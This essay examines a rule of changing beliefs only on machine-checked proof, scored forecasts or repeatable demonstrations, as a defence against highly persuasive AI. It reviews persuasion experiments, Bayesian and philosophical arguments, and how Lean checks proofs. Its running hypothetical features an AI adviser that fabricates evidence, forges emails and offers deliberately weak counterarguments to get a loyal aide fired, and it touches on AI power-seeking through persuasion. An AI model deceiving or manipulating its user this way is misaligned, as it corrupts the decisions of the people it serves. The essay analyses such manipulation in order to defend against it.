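# Accepting only what can be checked: proof, prediction and demonstration as a filter on belief

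## The rule and the persuader it is meant to stop

A verification rule is a policy of changing a belief only after the claim has passed a stated check, such as a computer verifying its proof line by line. Parts of the idea are old. Mathematicians expect proofs, and many courts exclude hearsay however convincing it sounds. The idea matters more now that AI systems can out-argue most people, because a listener who cannot tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one needs another way to decide what to believe.

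The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of a busy politician who relies on an AI adviser that has been right for months. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The adviser then reports that a longtime aide is secretly undermining the politician. Over the next month, other sources seem to support the accusation. The chief of staff mentions that the aide has barely been at work, a think tank publishes graphs showing how badly the aide's foreign-policy advice has turned out, and constituents write in about an issue the aide said to ignore. When the politician asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it gives the weakest counterarguments available. The accusation is false, and all of the support traces back to the adviser,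 which fabricated the report, wrote some of the emails and amplified the rest.

The politician sensibly looks for corroboration and asks for counterarguments, but these precautions fail because one party supplies all the evidence and arguments.

### Stating the rule

Under this rule, an audience changes a belief only after the claim itself has passed a check that the audience chose beforehand and the claimant does not control. The audience does not change a belief because of the claimant's arguments, documents or word. The claimant is the person or system that wants the audience to believe the claim, and may be far more capable than the audience. The verifier is the program, scoring body, laboratory or person that carries out the check.

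If the audience gives a claim *p* the probability P(*p*) before the claimant speaks, it keeps that probability, however persuasive the claimant is, until the verifier reports a pass. The check's soundness determines how much a pass should then raise the probability. A check is sound if false claims do not pass it, or pass only with a known small probability. Passing a check that lets through half of all false claims can at most double the odds on *p*, while passing one that lets through one in a thousand can multiply them by up to a thousand.

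The version of interest here admits three checks:

- A machine-checked proof: an AI system claims that a sorting program always returns its list in the right order, and hands over a proof written in Lean, a proof assistant (a program in which people write proofs so that a computer can check each step).
- A scored record of forecasts: a forecaster has published several hundred dated probabilities about inflation, an outside body has scored every one of them against what happened, and the audience takes the next forecast seriously because the scores are good.
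- A demonstration that others can repeat: a company claims that its catalyst doubles the yield of a reaction, and laboratories with no tie to the company follow the recipe and get the doubled yield.

None of these settles whether the aide is disloyal. A track record in the strict sense is a full, dated list of predictions with scores, and the politician has only a memory of the adviser's months of good advice, in which the $40 million stands out. Under the rule, the politician goes on trusting the aide exactly as much as before. The politician could also ask the adviser for something checkable, such as a dated forecast of which confidential memos will reach the press next month. But an adviser with access to the memos could make the forecast come true by leaking them itself.

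### Versions of the rule

Such a rule has to specify what the audience does with a claim that nobody has checked. They can ignore it, which means hearing it and leaving the probability they assign to it unchanged. They can discount it, moving that probability only part of the way the argument would otherwise have moved it. Or they can avoid hearing it by using a screen that lets only checked claims through. An AI developer might do this by allowing a new system to output only formal proofs. Ignoring is the strictest option and probably the hardest to keep to, since people have to sit through a brilliant case without changing their minds at all. A screen takes no willpower, but someone has to run it, and the claimant then has a reason to persuade that person.

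Anyone adopting the rule must also decide which sources it covers. Most of what people know comes through testimony, which means learning something because someone says so, without checking it oneself. Demanding proof of all of it, even train times, would be impractical, so a workable rule will probably cover only suspect sources, such as any AI system that can out-argue its user. But the audience then has to know where a claim came from. The politician's chief of staff is a trusted person who may be repeating what the adviser suggested, and a rule that covers only the adviser would let the politician accept the same claim from the chief of staff.

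How the rule can be enforced also depends on who adopts it. A person has only self-discipline. An institution can write the rule into its procedures. A ministry, for example, might let its officials believe what they like about a colleague but forbid dismissing one on evidence that an AI system produced or selected. The developer of an AI agent, a program that gathers information and acts on a user's behalf, can build the check into the software so that an unchecked web page never triggers a payment.

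All of these versions of the rule take time to apply. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that people who slow themselves down by distrusting their AI systems will lose out to people who trust theirs. If so, people will face the most pressure to drop the rule where the AI's advice is usually best.

### Fact-checking, scepticism and staying away

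Fact-checking is the practice closest to this rule: a fact-checker picks out a claim, looks for outside evidence, weighs the sources and reaches a verdict. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) proposed building these steps into AI agents to defend them against web pages that contain false information but no hidden commands for a filter to catch. Its test used 60 invented cases in which a search returned a misleading document and a model had to decide whether to pass it on to the user. Without protection, the 19 models passed on between 62% and 98% of the attacks. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 90% to 45% with a fact-check, to 25% with a warning about the source, and to 7% with both. The source warning lowered the rate more than the fact-check for every model tested, which is some support for a rule based on who is speaking.

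Still, a fact-checker has to judge the evidence, and in the politician's case the claimant supplied it. A competent fact-checker would find a report, a witness and a full inbox. Under a verification rule, nobody has to make that judgement, because corroboration isn't enough for a claim to pass.

General scepticism takes less effort than the verification rule but is vaguer. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a mild form of it. Before chatting with a model that was trying to change their view, some participants read a general warning and others read nothing. In one study, a third group read the warning and also learned the model's specific motives. The warning gave some protection, but general scepticism gives a reader no way to tell which claims to doubt or when to stop doubting. Under the verification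 rule, a reader fully accepts a claim once it passes the check, even if it comes from the least trusted source.

Another option is to refuse contact altogether. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a possible outcome in which people who fear manipulation by someone else's AI limit themselves and their children to content that fits their ideology. In the extreme case, society splits into isolated groups. The verification rule at least lets people accept claims that an outsider can prove or demonstrate.

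### How persuasive AI systems are now

The best measurements come from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to discuss an issue with a chatbot and record their opinions before and after. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three of these for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Of eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the case to the individual added less than half a point. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The team also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and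 found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Unlike that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against very strong human opponents, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on attitudes, each conversation concerned one of ten UK policy positions and ran for a median of 14 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They picked the positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 top prize. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points, more than any human group did.

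| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came mostly from volume. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it exactly tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This is a problem for the discounting version of the rule, because a claimant can make up for any fixed discount by talking more. A listener who gives 37 claims a quarter of their normal weight has still taken on the equivalent of about nine, not far short of the 12 that were enough to tie with the debaters.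 This calculation is rough, since claims don't simply add up.

The effects extend to behaviour, at least when the stakes are low. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose books. The share who chose a sponsored title ranged from 22% in the weakest condition to 61% in the strongest, compared with the 20% expected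 from random picking.

### How far that is from a superhuman persuader

The rule assumes a superhuman persuader that can make almost any claim, true or false, convincing to a human audience. The AI in these experiments was far less persuasive than that. Among people who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. About half of the opponents still did not support the position after talking to the AI, even though expert debaters had picked the positions as the easiest to argue. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the attitude experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new gift.

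The effects are smaller still outside paid conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began quietly arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions spread), while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Four in ten users in the stealth group never encountered the topic, and the group as a whole rated the chatbot as more biased and was less keen to keep using it.

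This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly steer a whole population through passing remarks. It is less informative about the politician's case. Someone who consults an adviser every day already gives it their attention, and the adviser in that story argues at length, whereas the stealth chatbot wrote a median of 54 words on its subject per conversation. The participants also knew that they were in a study.

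Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, nevertheless expects several bottlenecks to hold AI persuasion back for the foreseeable future. Winning someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI models were superhuman persuaders in practice, the effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use them. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, largely agrees about the present, and places AI's ability to persuade in the broad sense, including through relationships and mass movements, somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional.

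They disagree about the future. Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) considers persuasion well beyond the best humans reasonably likely in the near future, though somewhat less likely than before to arrive ahead of fully automated AI research. By this it means an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, without hypnosis. The post *levels of superpersuasion* also describes systems that could make a person do anything their body is capable of, but it considers anything beyond a charismatic leader who can address millions of people individually unlikely, mainly because the channel is narrow. A chess program far better than any human still loses to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces, and a persuader limited to text may be in a similar position. The post quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who rejects the idea that ten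 well-chosen words could make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." However, researchers can build innocuous-looking inputs that force a specific output from an AI model, and nobody has ruled out that human brains have similar weak points.

Measured trends only modestly support the idea of a sudden leap in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a curve in 2025 which implies that a hundredfold increase in training compute would add about 3 points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a developer who trained a model intensively for persuasion might achieve a larger gain than the curve suggests.

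How much this dispute matters depends on what the rule is for. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI trying to take power would need no more influence over people than twentieth-century dictators had over their subjects. The politician's adviser needs less, because it only has to convince a listener who already trusts it of one false claim about one person. The essay that introduced the adviser also says it probably could not convince anyone that 1+1=3. The most relevant finding here from the 2026 experiments may be that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion, and that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied. If that holds generally, being convinced by such a system is very weak evidence that it is right, even at today's level of skill.

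## When it is rational to disregard an argument you cannot refute

Most people expect a listener who cannot find the flaw in an argument to take its conclusion more seriously. A listener who follows the verification rule does not. The politician may find every step of the adviser's case against the aide compelling, have no reply to it, and still think the aide exactly as likely to be loyal as before. The argument for behaving this way has four premises:

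1. The claimant can make true and false claims about equally convincing.
2. If so, a listener's being convinced is no evidence that the claim is true.
3. A check that true claims pass far more often than false ones is still evidence, whoever the claimant is.
4. A listener cannot reliably discount an argument after hearing it.

If all four premises hold, the listener should wait for the check instead of listening and then trying to correct for the claimant's skill. The two premises about evidence are almost matters of arithmetic. The premises about the claimant's power and the listener's weakness are empirical, and both hold only with qualifications.

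### How far a convincing case should move a belief

Suppose the politician starts with a 10% probability that the aide is disloyal, which is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities, a convincing case multiplies those odds by the probability that such a case would appear if the aide were disloyal, divided by the probability that it would appear if the aide were loyal. If these two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 9 and the probability of disloyalty rises to 50%. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the odds are multiplied by 1.125 and the probability of disloyalty rises only to about 11%. If they are equal, it stays at 10%.

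The argument could be identical each time, and the politician equally sure of it. The situations differ in how well the adviser could have argued if the aide had been loyal. Rereading the argument more carefully therefore doesn't help much, because the missing information is about the adviser.

The same formula applies to checks. If true claims pass a check with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.001, a pass raises the politician's confidence in the claim from 10% to 99%, however eloquent the adviser is. A failure lowers it from 10% to about 1%. The politician should therefore leave the belief unchanged if nobody has run the check or if most true claims would fail it too, but should lower it if the claim fails a check that a true claim would have passed easily.

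The premise about the claimant's power holds in full only for a claimant that can make falsehoods convincing and has no scruples about arguing for them. The 0.8 in the example combines how well the adviser can argue for a falsehood with how often it tries. Suppose it could make any claim convincing nine times in ten, but argued for false claims only a tenth as often as for true ones. Its arguments would then raise the politician's confidence from 10% to about 53%. Superhuman skill alone therefore doesn't make an argument worthless, although here the increase comes entirely from the adviser's honesty, and stating the conclusion without the argument would have worked as well. If the politician thinks the adviser is equally likely to be strictly honest or willing to argue for anything, the right figure is 18%.

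### Learned helplessness and the closed mind

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reaching a similar conclusion from experience. As a young man he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and thought he was obviously right. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, and the replies to them, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped going back and forth when he read other crackpots, whose theories of the ancient world were just as convincing but contradicted one another. He decided that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and would accept the view of professional archaeologists. He calls ignoring such arguments "the correct Bayesian action", since a false argument sounds as convincing to him as a true one.

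Reading several crackpots also let him estimate roughly how often false theories in their field seem proven, a rate the politician had to guess. If five theories all seem proven but no two can both be true, at least four are false. A listener could try the same test with an AI system by asking separate copies to argue each side. The test works only if every copy tries equally hard, and the politician's adviser deliberately gave weak counterarguments when asked.

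Alexander limits the habit to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, though he thinks most people should use it more widely. He concedes that people who never learn it are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The habit also protects whatever a person believed first, so someone raised among astrologers would use it to dismiss the case against astrology. The verification rule has the same defect. If the adviser had spent a year shaping the politician's views before the politician adopted the rule, the rule would preserve those views.

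In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends the stronger claim that people often shouldn't be open-minded towards an argument. He counts them as open-minded only if they are willing to lose confidence after spending time on the argument, finding each step compelling and failing to expose a flaw. Nobody gives up arithmetic on meeting a clever proof that 1=0, or concludes that a rabbit has materialised because they cannot see how the magician did it. Fantl extends this to controversial questions in politics, religion and science. On his account, an argument has the least force when it would be unsurprising for this particular listener to find it flawless even if it were misleading. Someone who knows no statistics can therefore keep a belief despite a statistical argument against it, provided the belief rests on something they do handle competently. The politician,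 for example, may be hopeless at judging a think tank's graphs but has worked beside the aide for years.

Almost every argument from a superhuman persuader fits Fantl's description, because it would be unsurprising to find any of them flawless. But Fantl is defending things that people already know. If the politician had hired the aide last week, there would be no knowledge to defend, and only the calculation about likelihoods would apply. Fantl also observes that a writer who presents the opposing case well trains readers to judge the argument, which makes it harder for them to dismiss it. A skilled persuader could presumably exploit this by giving its listener a short course in the subject, with material selected to make the listener feel like an expert.

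### Good's theorem and the value of free evidence

The most serious objection to ignoring arguments comes from decision theory. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. On the theory he was criticising, a bettor who knows only that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse and a bettor who knows much more can both hold correct probabilities that the horse will win. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a proof that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the proof in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

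In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz reduces the proof to a comparison of two quantities. Let E₁, E₂, … be the possible results of looking, and let EU(A | Eₖ) be the expected utility of act A given result Eₖ.

- Choosing now: the maximum, over acts A, of Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(A | Eₖ)
- Looking first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) × the maximum, over acts A, of EU(A | Eₖ)

Someone who chooses now must pick one act for every possible result, while someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result. The average of these best values is never lower than the highest average value that any single act can give. Good counted consulting one's own memory as another observation, so the theorem also bears on ignoring an argument one has already heard.

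The politician's decision shows the theorem's force and its limits. Suppose keeping a disloyal aide does 10 units of harm, dismissing a loyal one does 5, and the right decision does none. If the probability of disloyalty is 10%, the expected harm is 1 from keeping the aide and 4.5 from dismissal. Dismissal is better once the probability exceeds one in three.

| What the politician does | Chance of a convincing case if disloyal / if loyal | Expected cost |
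|---|---|---|
| Doesn't listen | – | 1.00 |
| Listens and knows the chances | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Listens and knows the chances | 0.9 / 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Listens but believes the chances are 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 3.70 |

Good's theorem implies that a politician who knows how persuasive the adviser is either gains from listening or loses nothing. But if the politician mistakes a strong persuader for a weak one, he or she dismisses many loyal aides and does nearly four times as badly as a politician who never listened.

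The most important assumption here is that the listener will revise beliefs correctly, which includes knowing how the evidence came to be there. The theorem also requires that getting the evidence has no drawback, that the listener will act on the revised beliefs, and that learning does not itself change what the acts are worth. The last condition fails in Schwarz's example of reading a crime novel's plot summary before deciding whether to read the novel. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes the standard view among Bayesians, which is that supposed exceptions all involve a hidden drawback to learning. That view may save the theorem, but it doesn't help the politician, for whom the hidden drawback is the risk of being fooled.

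Good's theorem also requires precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by the philosophers Bradley and Steele, shows that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, on the existing theories of how such people should decide. A listener facing a persuader of unknown strength probably has imprecise beliefs. The listener need not be certain of what they learn, however, because Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to uncertain evidence.

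False evidence causes a different problem. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, imagines someone who is 99% sure that a wall is red and 1% sure that it is white under red light. The wall will look red either way. If the person will count "the wall is red" as evidence after looking, they know before entering the room that their confidence will rise to 100%. Das argues that refusing free evidence can be rational in such cases. The politician faces a similar choice, since the adviser's case will look convincing whether or not the aide is disloyal. One solution is to count as evidence only that a convincing case has appeared, and not that the aide leaked a memo. This takes discipline when the case consists of vivid details about a particular person.

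### The dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke found an argument that seems to recommend ignoring evidence against anything one knows, though this sounds dogmatic. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets it out as follows. Suppose someone knows that *p*. If *p* is true, any evidence against it is misleading, because it leads to a false conclusion. So this person knows that all evidence against *p* is misleading. Anyone who knows that a kind of action leads to something they want above all to avoid should resolve not to take it. Accepting evidence against *p* leads to losing a true belief. The person should therefore resolve now never to let such evidence influence them, and could apparently do this for everything they know.

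Gilbert Harman's standard reply is that once strong evidence against *p* arrives, the person no longer knows *p*, and so no longer knows that the evidence is misleading. As Salow (2024) explains in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, this leaves a puzzle about precautions taken beforehand, such as swallowing a pill that prevents a change of mind. The verification rule is a precaution of this kind. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts the paradox's conclusion for things that a person really does know, and compares that person to an airport guard who knows that a passenger is harmless and can skip the search. But guards are sometimes wrong about what they know. Biro, in *“Dogmatism” and Dogmatism*, denies that there is a paradox, on the related ground that people's attitude to evidence depends on what they think they know.

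In his footnotes, Salow notes that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic when people won't respond to it rationally, though he assumes throughout that they will. The same may be true when someone can expect to receive false evidence. He also considers a reader who learns a football result from one newspaper and then sees a different result in another. If somebody picked the second paper because it disagreed, the reader can reasonably keep the original belief, since picking papers that way mostly turns up false reports. A claimant with a motive picks evidence in much the same way.

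The rule also differs from Kripke's resolution, in which the dogmatist ignores all evidence against *p*, including a proof. Someone who follows the verification rule accepts the proof, but ignores unchecked arguments both for and against their existing opinions. An adviser that spent a month praising the aide should have no more effect than one that spent it accusing the aide. People will probably find the rule harder to remember when an unchecked argument supports their opinion.

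### Hearing a claim without believing it

The premise that listeners cannot discount what they hear has a strong and a weak version. The strong version goes back to Spinoza, who held that understanding a statement involves believing it, at least for a moment, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Descartes thought people could understand a statement first and decide afterwards whether to believe it.

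Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, reported three experiments supporting Spinoza's view. In one, participants read a crime report containing statements marked as false and then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch for the digit 5 in a moving string of numbers while reading. According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, these participants recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice that when they made it look worse. Participants without the digit task recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively.

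Later work has weakened the strong version. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated one of Gilbert's experiments with statements that varied in plausibility. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) showed 208 people 60 advertising claims, most with a badge marking them true or false. If people stored every claim as true and tagged only the false ones, they should have remembered "false" badges better than "true" ones. Nadarevic and Bell found no significant difference after correcting for guessing. Their participants had no distracting second task, so the result doesn't rule out that a tired or busy listener believes too much.

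Readers seem to check plausibility automatically, but against what they already believe. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) reports four experiments on scientific controversies in which people had particular trouble rejecting false claims that fitted their views. This suggests that a persuader could benefit from starting with the listener's own opinions.

The weak version, that people discount too little even when they know they should, has better support. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people an AI-faked video of an official admitting to a bribe. On a guilt scale from −3 to +3, viewers who saw no warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those who first read that the video was a deepfake averaged 0.62, and a control group who could not hear the confession averaged −0.29. Measured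 against the control group, the warning removed just over 60% of the video's effect. Even people who said they believed the warning relied on the confession. But the official was fictional, and some participants may have been answering about the story rather than the evidence.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested a different story, in which a fake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants. A warning again reduced the effect without removing it, and attacking the witness's credibility did not make the warning more effective. The warning described the content only as likely to be false, so some remaining suspicion of the politician was reasonable.

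The evidence on written arguments is less clear. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The message moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling them that an AI had written it made no significant difference, although 92% of those given a label believed it. But the label described the AI as an expert model, which gave readers little reason for distrust, so the study doesn't show whether people can discount a message when they have good reason to distrust its source.

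These findings count against ignoring an argument too, because that means discounting it completely. Someone who can remove only 60% of an argument's effect cannot remove all of it by adopting a stricter rule. The premise therefore supports the versions of the rule that don't depend on willpower, such as a screen or an institution's written procedure. Fantl makes a similar recommendation for a different reason. He thinks that listening to an argument with a closed mind often requires insincerity or disrespect, and that in many such cases it is better not to engage.

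### Discounting instead of ignoring

For listeners who can manage it, discounting an argument is better in principle than ignoring it. The politician who knows that the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 should move from 10% to 11%, so ignoring the adviser leaves the estimate only one point too low. With a weak persuader, the politician who stays at 10% is 40 points too low, because 50% would be right. Ignoring an argument therefore does little harm when the claimant is both highly skilled and willing to deceive, and does more harm when the claimant is less skilled or less willing to deceive.

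Discounting also leaves some room for error. In the politician's decision, a convincing case leads to dismissal only if the politician believes the ratio of the two chances is above 4.5. The true ratio is 1.125, so the politician can overrate the argument up to fourfold and still make the right choice. Someone with a lower threshold for acting would have less room for error.

The worst mistake is to discount each claim separately. If a listener gave each of the AI debaters' 37 or so claims a likelihood ratio of only 1.125 and treated them as independent, their confidence in the conclusion would rise from 10% to about 90%. But a persuader that can produce one convincing claim for a falsehood can usually produce 36 more, so the claims are not independent, and the listener should apply a single discount to the whole argument.

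An ideal reasoner cannot expect, before hearing a case, to end up more convinced on average, because any predictable rise should already be part of their present belief. So a listener who can foresee leaving every conversation closer to the claimant's view is discounting too little, apart from odd cases like Das's wall. The claimant can still gain from listeners who expect no such shift. *Calibrate Your Ad Response* points out that advertisements can be profitable even if they leave viewers' average estimate unchanged, because they spread the estimates out. If most people rate a car just below the point at which they would buy it, a wider spread pushes more of them past that point.

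The politician could combine the two approaches by writing down a probability and a provisional decision before each conversation. Afterwards the notes show how far the belief has moved. Unless something has passed a check, the politician can go back to the earlier decision, even while feeling convinced by the argument.

### Clifford, James and Ayer

The rule resembles two older principles that make much larger claims. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. His example is a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford holds him guilty even if the ship arrives safely. Clifford's principle is a moral duty that covers every belief, and a good argument can satisfy it. The verification rule is a precaution against certain claimants,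 and someone can adopt it without thinking it wrong for others not to.

Clifford's principle can even conflict with the rule. Clifford would ask what the politician's present trust in the aide is based on, while the rule leaves that trust in place. A modern shipowner might also use the rule as an excuse, saying that an AI system's warning about the hull had passed no check. But he could have had the hull surveyed, and someone who refuses to act on arguments has all the more reason to pay for checks. At the costs assumed for the politician, even a 10% suspicion justifies paying up to 1 unit for a check that would settle the matter.

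William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He argued that seeking truth and avoiding error are different aims, and that a person who cares only about avoiding error will miss truths worth having. When a choice is live, unavoidable and important, and evidence cannot settle it, he thought people were entitled to believe according to their hopes and feelings. Some beliefs also help make themselves true. People who assume that others will like them often make friends that way, and a politician who demanded proof of an aide's loyalty might well lose that loyalty.

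James was right that following the rule means missing some truths. But his permission is dangerous around a skilled persuader, who would exploit someone's hopes in exactly the important choices that evidence cannot settle. When a choice is unavoidable, a politician who follows the rule acts on the belief they held before the adviser spoke.

Under Ayer's verification principle, from *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), a statement has literal meaning only if it is true or false by definition or if some possible observation would help show whether it is true. Ayer concluded that much of metaphysics and theology was neither true nor false. The verification rule doesn't imply anything like this. "The aide is disloyal" is meaningful, and may be true, even if no check will ever show it.

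### Whether the rule passes its own test

Critics soon applied Ayer's principle to itself. It doesn't seem to be true by definition, and no observation bears on it, so by its own standard it appears meaningless. Ayer later said that he meant it as a definition. A similar objection applies to the verification rule. Nobody has a machine-checked proof, a scored record or a repeatable demonstration showing that people should follow it, so a person who accepts it seems to have done so because of an argument.

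The usual answer is that the rule is a policy, which is neither true nor false, so it doesn't have to pass its own test. But people still need reasons to adopt a policy, and those reasons are beliefs. Some of these could be checked. The arithmetic about likelihoods is easy to prove in Lean, and repeatable experiments could measure how persuasive a system is when it argues for falsehoods and how well people discount what it says. The policy also rests on the judgement that accepting a false belief planted by a persuader is worse than missing a true one. No check settles that, and James and Clifford weighed the two errors differently.

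It also matters who argues for the rule. The rule covers claimants who might be able to convince people of a falsehood, and a person can adopt it on ordinary grounds before dealing with any of them. Someone who first hears the case for it from a superhuman persuader is in a worse position, because the persuader might recommend the rule when the listener's beliefs already suit the persuader, or when it wants the listener to ignore a rival's warnings. Later arguments for dropping the rule need the same suspicion, which makes a bad version of the rule hard for someone who follows it to correct.

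One remedy is for the politician to keep a dated list of every claim the rule led them to set aside, and check later how many were true. If nearly all were, the adviser was more honest than the politician had assumed, and the politician lost a lot by ignoring it. A patient adviser could fill the list with harmless truths, so the politician should look separately at the claims where a lie would have benefited the adviser.

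## Machine-checked proof: what it establishes and what it leaves open

Of the checks that the verification rule admits, a machine-checked proof gives a clever claimant the least room to mislead. A fully written-out proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Finding one can take centuries, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can find a long proof by trying them all. Checking one is mechanical, because the checker only has to confirm that each step obeys the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to Metamath, whose checker takes up 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

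With a machine-checked proof, a listener can be far less able than the claimant and still catch any false step. Human referees are slower and less reliable than a proof checker. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, experts spent two months on it before one of them asked a question that exposed a gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

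### How a proof assistant works

Someone who wants Lean to check a theorem first writes the statement in Lean's own language. A very simple one is "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true". Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair made up of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To prove the example, the author needs a function that takes a pair and swaps its halves:

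`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

This object is the proof term. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, computes the term's type and compares it with the statement. Here `h` is a proof of "A and B", so `h.2` proves B, `h.1` proves A, and the new pair proves "B and A". If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the term would have the wrong type and the kernel would reject it.

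Proof terms for serious theorems are enormous, and hardly anyone writes them by hand. Instead, people and AI systems write short commands called tactics, which search for a suitable term. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including AI-generated code, as "untrusted search". Even if a tactic is badly written or comes from an untrusted AI system, the kernel should still reject any term that doesn't prove the statement.

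Every proof also starts from axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to treat related objects as equal (as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4), and to pick an object from any collection that isn't empty. An author can add more. The politician's adviser could add the axiom "the aide is disloyal", and the kernel would then accept a proof that the aide is disloyal. A careful reader therefore has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem. That list would include the adviser's axiom, as well as any placeholder that Lean inserted where an author left a proof unfinished.

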